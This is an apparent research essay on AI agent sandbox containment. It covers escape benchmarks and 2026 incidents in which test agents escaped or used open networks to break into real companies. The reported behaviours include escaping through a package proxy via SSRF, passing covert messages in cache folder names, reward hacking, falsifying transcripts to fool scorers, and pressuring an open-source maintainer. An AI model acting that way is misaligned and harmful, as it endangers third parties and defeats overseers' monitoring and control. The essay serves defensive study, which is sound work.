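The chance that an agent escapes from a working system is roughly the chance that the system has a usable weakness, times the chance that the agent tries to exploit it, times the chance that the attempt succeeds. SandboxEscapeBench plants the weakness and tells the agent to attack, so it mainly measures the last factor. Mythos Preview's 0.84 is therefore not its chance of escaping from a working system, which would have none of the ten published flaws if fully patched, and where a monitor might stop the agent before it got out.

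The benchmark also doesn't set an upper limit on what agents can do. Marchand and colleagues used a simple agent program, and they think web search, long-term memory or better planning tools might improve the results. No task requires agents to exploit a previously unknown flaw, which could work even on a fully patched system.

The researchers still advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, because the first factor is often high. AISI says unsafe settings easily arise in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. Escaping from a privileged container, the kind Daytona starts, is among the benchmark's easiest tasks, and 11 of the 13 models with full results succeeded in every attempt. Nobody ran the benchmark on Daytona itself, which may differ in other ways.

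Marchand and colleagues also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum for strong separation and recommends running the container inside it. The nested test has the same structure, so one mistake in the container's settings exposes a virtual machine that holds little of value instead of the host.

All 18 weaknesses were detectable before the agent started. A program outside the container could have found the eight unsafe settings by reading the active configuration, and most of the published flaws by comparing software versions with a list of known vulnerabilities. An indicator that showed only whether the container was running would have looked normal in every task.

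### When the sandbox stops responding

In the longer runs, agents sometimes broke the sandbox instead of escaping from it. The sandbox became unresponsive in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. The agents caused these crashes by running destructive exploits, usually early in the attempt, and could no longer run commands afterwards. Some tried to tell the evaluators what had happened, and others guessed at the secret string.

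Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. That is true only if somebody investigates before the sandbox is restarted. Container systems can restart crashed containers automatically, which would give the agent another attempt and might erase the traces of the first.

A crash of the whole virtual machine is more suspicious than a crash of the container or the software managing it. Containers also fail for innocent reasons, such as running out of memory, and the benchmark has no harmless runs to measure how often this happens. But code in a properly confined container shouldn't be able to bring down the kernel that confines it. The researchers classified 75 crashes, seven more than the four models' figures add up to, and don't explain the difference. In 57 of them the container or the software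 managing it stopped working, and in 18 the whole virtual machine did. The virtual machine crashes typically followed attacks on the kernel.

A monitor inside the virtual machine would have failed when the machine did, so the monitor has to run outside it and treat a missing signal as a warning.

Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 attempts. An alarm that responded only to crashes, even if well placed, would have caught the 14 failures but might have missed every escape. The researchers searched only the failed attempts for crashes, so they don't know whether the successful ones left smaller traces. The alarm would be most useful against an agent that needs several tries, because an early crash could give the operator time to intervene.

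### What other tests measure, and what they miss

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and classifies six as escape or adversarial benchmarks. Among them, SandboxEval tests whether code written by models can leak data, change files without authorisation or make unwanted network connections when evaluators run it. RedCode instead tests whether an agent will write or run risky code, using more than 4,000 cases. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has eight challenges on escape, three on getting data past a network filter and four on finding planted credentials.

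Rashidi also describes a contest that came closer to real use. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, security researchers attacked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, another coding agent. Their attacks had to work through ordinary use of the product, and the rules excluded modes that skip permission checks. One entrant won $40,000 for exploiting a flaw in Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the companies already knew about. The contest had no planted weaknesses, but the attackers were people, and a few prizes can't show how often an agent would succeed.

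According to Rashidi, researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench tests attackers against only one design, and the five-product study covers several designs without using attackers. In *AgentEscapeBench*, models write attacks on several sandbox technologies, and each attack runs in a fresh virtual machine to see whether it works. The sandbox families it lists include Docker, gVisor, bubblewrap, Landlock and Firecracker, which would allow a direct comparison of most of the mechanisms in current products.

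Rashidi found other gaps that no paper in the survey fills. One study found ways around 69% to 98.6% of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands, depending on the kind of bypass, but no paper on isolation has retested its own defence against such bypasses. The enforcement mechanisms all depend on the policy being correct, so none deals with misconfiguration. No access-control paper addresses harmless actions that the user never asked for, which agents took in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic instructions.

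*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for combining partial tests, under which a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, if a company claims that an agent can't get customer data out of a sandbox, it needs evidence about the host boundary, the network boundary and the settings actually in use. Under this rule, a perfect result on an escape test would not strengthen the claim if nobody had tested the network filter.

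Singh and colleagues also warn about attacks on the test itself. An agent may be able to undermine a test without escaping the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out what it could from inside one of the Institute's sandboxes. It identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the Institute's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was being tested, and an agent that knows this may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Removing every identifying detail may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

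## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench are deliberate, and a virtual machine holds any agent that escapes the container. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a real test environment through unintentional flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read. They therefore left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6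 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

### An isolated test with one shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must exploit that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing such work.

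Each agent ran in its own container, with a shell, Python and tools for installing software. OpenAI controlled the network from outside the container, and the containers had no direct connection to the internet. To install a package, an agent contacted Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetches packages from public registries, stores copies and passes them on.

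Artifactory therefore had connections on both sides of the network boundary. The agents got out through server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. Such a request looks like Artifactory's normal traffic to the network controls. Artifactory had become a confused deputy because it used the network access OpenAI had given it to send the agents' requests. Browser agents that follow a web page's instructions with their user's authority are confused deputies too.

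On 9 July an agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. An indicator that counted blocked connections would have shown the filter working while the agent was already online.

Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to each other. Many agents used it at once, and it stored what they wrote, so one agent could leave a message for another. At first the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential. The messages leaked through a channel the sandbox kept open. After OpenAI withdrew the credential in July, the agents wrote their messages as folder names in Artifactory's cache. This is the storage channel from the Multics bulletin, except that a folder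 name holds a whole sentence instead of a single bit.

### Who saw the warning signs

The table shows what people could see at the time. It draws on OpenAI's technical report and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Visible sign | Who saw it | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access | a team at OpenAI | the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
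| 27 June | alert about a scan for open network services | OpenAI's on-call staff | as part of an ExploitGym run, which they said didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory outage, then an unauthorised user account | OpenAI's incident responders | as a takeover of Artifactory, which they rebuilt |
| by 13 July | intrusion into production systems | Hugging Face | as an attack by agents of unknown origin |
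| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | everyone, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | alert about unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI's security staff | as a problem with ExploitGym, unconnected to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | the same stolen credentials in both investigations | both companies | as one incident |

The first messages came from ordinary training, not from a hacking test. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the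 notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from these notes.

The on-call staff came closest to stopping this on 27 June, when the agents had already held administrator rights over Artifactory for a day. The staff correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice. In a test that tells agents to hack, staff may easily mistake a hacking alert for normal activity.

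After the outage, OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. A health check that repeated the known attack would have passed on 6 July. The repair had closed specific holes, but agents that were good at finding new ones still shared a complex program that could reach the internet.

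### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent with an impossible task started the main message board late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

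On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data, including more credentials. Other agents then used a different flaw in the same data-processing system to run their own commands.

Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of those active on the board at the time. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed customer content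 in only five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security staff didn't notice anything suspicious until six days later.

### Two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a language model that sorts through its security alerts. The company's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible, so they reported the attack to law enforcement.

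OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents breached the host boundary too, using a published kernel flaw to escape from a container and take over the machine it ran on. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report any tampering with the sensors, but an operator could no longer assume their readings were reliable.

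On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day.

For about a week, Hugging Face's logs therefore contained the clearest evidence that OpenAI's sandbox had failed. Third parties may be the first to notice when a network boundary breaks, but they can help only if they can trace the traffic to the operator.

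When the technical report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said it showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The report acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What the agents were trying to do

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had wanted the solutions to ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their transcripts would be checked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

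OpenAI did not use such a scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out, so they gained nothing from the attack even by their own standard of success.

OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It blames a combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew other agents in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more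 frequent during one of the main model's training runs.

This explanation is well supported because it is based partly on training records from before the attack. However, OpenAI was investigating its own model, and the outside review didn't cover training.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. People who saw only the agents' actions judged them more kindly. Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

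The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts so that the imagined scorer would pass them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain such false entries, though all the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the review, which found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. A monitor that relies on such transcripts needs a second record from outside the sandbox to compare them with.

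### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every workload in this research environment and at first denied all outbound traffic. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model. The longer-term plan in the August report includes changes already made and others still in development.

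The most relevant repair is a ban on indirect internet access. The old rule blocked only direct connections, which the agents did not need. High-risk workloads now may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled service that supplies cached web content to the tasks that need it. Firewalls separate from the sandbox enforce the ban, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits.

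OpenAI also wants several layers of confinement. Risky code must run in a virtual-machine sandbox, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster of machines. The virtual machines should make attacks like the one on 19 July harder, but they would have done little to stop the exit through Artifactory, because an agent only had to send requests to a service it was allowed to use. A second network filter would not have helped either if it also permitted traffic to Artifactory. OpenAI therefore plans to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that workloads can still reach.

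To test these limits, OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the research environment. A model that invents new attacks can test more than the known routes. Such a test might have found the second way through Artifactory before the evaluations resumed on 7 July. But if the attacking model finds no route, one may still exist, and a more capable model under test might find it.

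The new monitoring includes sensors on host machines, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and a tool under development for stopping every run of a given test at once. Another system checks the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. It is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

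OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The rule about pausing could matter more than the faster alert, because on 27 June staff had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but the test continued.

OpenAI also reports that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring for customers, but tests that deliberately switch safeguards off still need a strong sandbox.

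### A careless set-up or agents that outgrew it

The argument that OpenAI was careless rests on what it did and what it could have known before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI removed the safeguards from models it was testing for hacking ability, let them share a service that had internet access, and gave them a common credential and tasks that may have had no solution. One of its machines ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw, and its staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that was also an experiment that got out of control, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer crime law.

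Others place more weight on the agents' abilities. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and after OpenAI repaired it, they found another way through in only about a day of renewed testing. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, although OpenAI's models found some of these in the review after the incident. By working together, the agents also learned things that a single agent could not. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could see what happened after an agent submitted its answer. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

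This second explanation suits OpenAI because it shifts attention from the company's decisions to the technology. But carelessness alone can't explain why the early July repairs failed so quickly, since they might well have stopped agents that could only repeat published attacks.

The evidence of carelessness is nevertheless stronger for the July incident, because a fairly ordinary change would probably have prevented it. OpenAI could have given each test its own offline copy of the packages it needed. That would have removed both the message board and the route to the internet, however skilled the agents were. Somebody would have had to choose the packages in advance, and some tasks would have failed for lack of a library. This inconvenience is easier to justify with more capable agents, since they may find a new flaw in any service they can reach. A status indicator for such a test should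 therefore list every service the agent can reach and what that service can itself connect to, because "no direct internet access" remained an accurate description of the sandbox throughout the attack.

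## Tests whose network was open by mistake or by design

OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws in a shared service before they could reach Hugging Face. In other tests in 2026, agents broke into real companies without needing to escape a sandbox, because their machines had an ordinary internet connection. The staff in most of these tests believed there was no connection, but staff at the UK AI Security Institute had switched it on deliberately.

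### What the prompt said and what the machines could reach

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three. All happened in tests built by Irregular, a company AI developers hire to assess how dangerous their models could be as hackers. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a secret string. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

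Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Staff at both companies also believed this, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and doesn't explain what each had understood. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the string.

In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, so it attacked the real one. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for the fictional company to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third,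 an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The false statement in the prompt gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such reasoning as the explanation, but it withdrew that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. When its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. More accurate wording in the prompt might therefore not have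 prevented this attack, but the model could not have published the package from a closed network.

### Six months without anyone noticing

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. It had searched 141,006 runs, and the earliest incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found runs with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. The mistaken belief about the network had therefore lasted about six months, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the connection was open throughout.

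The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

No alarm had led anyone to the problem before July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of that month hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

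Irregular's August statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, explains why the attacks were hard to find in the logs. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic's first count found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so checking the connection itself might have taken only one run.

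Because transcripts are hard to search, other organisations' reassurances should also be treated with some caution. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### One contractor and four AI developers

Irregular tested models for several companies, and the same problem affected at least four of them. The table shows the incidents whose details are public.

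| Model | What it did to real systems | Made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | broke into outside systems | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published malicious software and broke into a security company | 30 July |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | broke into one company's application | 30 July |
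| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | broke into one company and changed its internal systems | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini | got into systems at three companies | 18 September |

The fourth developer was OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI's case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In Meta's case, the detail about changes to the victim's systems comes from an unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

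Google's tests took place in May. Gemini guessed a password at a company that had the same name as its fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It entered the other two companies' systems with credentials it found in public online repositories. Irregular says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said no announcement was needed because Gemini had stopped by itself each time, which showed that the safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a fair point about the model's conduct but not about the sandbox, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems.

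Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. It focuses on the scenario in which the company's name matched that of a little-known real website, which its staff had missed when they checked the name. This single-scenario explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The matching name can't explain the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. All of Anthropic's cases had the open connection in common.

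### Who should have checked the connection

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic says that either it or Irregular could have prevented Anthropic's incidents or made them less likely, for instance by validating every path to the internet beforehand. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the customer. Neither company says in its account which of them was responsible for testing the connection before a run.

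In a letter to Anthropic dated 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth.

Both companies had reason to make the check. Irregular had built the environment and could inspect its network. Anthropic knew that it had supplied models without their usual safeguards, and its own prompt contained the false claim. Each could easily assume that the other had made sure. It would make sense for the contractor to run the test and for the developer to withhold the model until it has seen the result.

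Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April it had been strengthening security across the company, including by setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic also found various sandbox misconfigurations in its own recent evaluations. Models had made use of them, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

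Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. During the evaluation, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the evaluation if the model goes beyond its scope.

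Another of the new practices is to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. Some models do respond to such limits. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

Irregular went further than Anthropic's rules require. According to Semafor, it cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

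### What a connection test would have caught

To be useful in these tests, a status display would have had to compare the intended network state with the actual one and raise an alarm if they differed. A display based on the test's specification would have shown "no internet access" and reassured staff at both companies. A count of blocked connections would have stayed at zero, because nothing was blocking them. A display of the live network settings might have shown that access was on, but Irregular considers internet access essential to some realistic tests, so its staff might not have found that unusual.

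The most direct way to check whether the network is open is to try to connect. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside address that the tester controls. If it succeeds when the policy is "no internet", the run doesn't start. The script should also contact something that the policy permits, such as the model's service, because a broken script that can't connect to anything would otherwise make an open network look closed.

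This would very probably have stopped the Irregular runs before they began, since the models needed no trick to get online. But the script has to run on every machine that the agent could take over. Anthropic says the open connection was on the machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation. A test only on the machine where the agent starts could miss a second machine, inside the simulated company, that connects to the real internet.

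How often the script runs also matters. Anthropic's new rule calls for verification before every evaluation, but one evaluation can include thousands of runs. If someone changes the network halfway through the evaluation, only a test before each run would catch it, and a 34-hour run needs further tests during it. The check covers only the routes it tries, so it would have missed the indirect route that OpenAI's agents used.

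### When the internet is meant to be open

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The agents worked in virtual machines, and AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. Because this access was intentional, the sandbox would have passed any test that compared its network with its policy. AISI had also switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. No agent tried to escape from its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

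But in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

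One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines couldn't prevent this, because all the agents could reach GitHub.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

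The sandbox was intact, since its policy allowed internet access. The agents broke an unwritten expectation that they would use the internet only to fetch tools. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions.

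Later experiments suggest that better information alone would not have stopped the attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes follow-up analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 persisted even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm and carried on.

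AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and building finer network controls into its simulated networks. An allowlist of download sites would have blocked Tor, but it would probably have included GitHub, where many programmers publish hacking tools. Agents could still have posted code there unless a filter checked each request, as ceLLMate does.

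## A proposal to show sandbox health, and what products show today

Irregular and its customers trusted an incorrect description of a test network. In 2025, Feng and colleagues had proposed that an agent's interface show users the condition of its sandbox, and that regulators make this an early requirement.

### Six patterns from 22 agents

Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT agent. They tried the systems themselves where they could and otherwise worked from papers and demonstration videos. They then grouped similar features into six patterns that regulation could target:

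- The interface shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
- On sensitive pages, such as a bank's, the user has to supervise the agent directly.
- The user can set rules, for example about when the agent must ask for approval.
- The user can inspect and edit what the agent has stored about them.
- If the agent has low-level environment control, the interface shows that it is working in a sandbox and how healthy that sandbox is.

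The proposal's examples of health information are the sandbox's age and any evidence of "activity leakage". It doesn't define leakage, so the term could cover both escapes and leaks through permitted channels.

Many of the 22 systems showed that the agent was in a sandbox, but hardly any showed the sandbox's health. The exact number is unclear because the paper's main text says few developers communicate sandbox health, while a caption says "one of the systems analyzed have" such indicators, possibly a typo for "none".

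The proposal is also meant to push developers to improve their monitoring, because a company can't display signs of a broken sandbox until it has built something that looks for them. A law about the interface would do this without having to prescribe how the monitoring works.

### The case for regulating it early

Feng and colleagues would start with the patterns that developers have the least reason to adopt voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use. A health display has less commercial appeal because it would usually show nothing and occasionally show that the product had failed.

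Besides weak incentives, health displays face unsolved technical problems. Feng and colleagues leave open which measures best track sandbox health, and how to test a sandbox's strength without the risks of breaking it. They also warn that poor measures could mislead users into thinking a broken sandbox is healthy. A law that required a health display before good measures existed could make this more likely, because the easiest way to comply would be to show something simple, such as how long the sandbox has been running. A narrower rule would be safer at first. It could require the interface to state the policy in force and the time and result of the last test, without summing them up as "healthy".

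Feng and colleagues cite existing laws on interfaces as precedents. Marketing emails in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada must offer a one-click way to unsubscribe. American and European accessibility laws require interfaces that people with visual or motor impairments can use, and privacy laws in the EU and California require consent or opt-out controls. None of these laws concerns sandboxes, and the paper cites no law or standard that requires a display of sandbox health. Such a requirement may still exist, because the paper is a study of interfaces, not a legal survey.

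An unsubscribe button is also easier to regulate than a health display. An inspector can click the button and see whether the emails stop, whereas a health display can look correct and still be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore want evaluators such as AISI and METR to check that a required feature behaves as expected. Evaluators could use AISI's planted weaknesses for this. They could put the sandbox inside a second one, let an agent escape the inner sandbox through a known weakness, and see whether the display changes.

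### What four products display

In Claude Code, the command `/sandbox` opens a panel. According to Anthropic, one tab shows the resolved settings, which combine those of the user, the project and any administrator. This is useful because the policy may be spread across several settings files. Another command, `claude doctor`, warns about some entries that don't do what they appear to do, such as an ambiguously written network address.

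The user has to open the panel, though, and some of its information can go out of date. Claude Code checks for missing programs only at start-up. The list of permitted sites can also leave out sites that commands can reach. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code allows connections to sites that aren't on the list, unless someone has locked the list. In auto mode, a second model can approve extra sites for a single command without adding them to the settings.

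Codex warns Linux users at start-up if bubblewrap is missing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) also reports a clear setting for Codex's automatic reviewer, which is off by default. The warning concerns whether the sandbox can start, and the setting determines who approves actions, so neither shows the user whether anything has crossed a boundary.

Cursor users may not even be able to tell which commands ran in the sandbox. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *Make Make sandbox vs. non-sandbox command execution unmistakable*, a user complains that only a small visual cue distinguishes sandboxed from unsandboxed commands before they run, and that the two look identical afterwards. The user says this makes it easy to run a dangerous command outside the sandbox by accident, and hard to tell whether the sandbox caused a failure. They suggest putting a red frame around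 unsandboxed commands and a grey one around sandboxed commands, and keeping the frames after the commands run. The thread had no replies in March 2026, although Cursor may have changed the display since.

This is one user's complaint, but a permanent label would be useful in any product. Someone investigating a deleted folder or stolen key needs to know which commands had unrestricted access to the machine.

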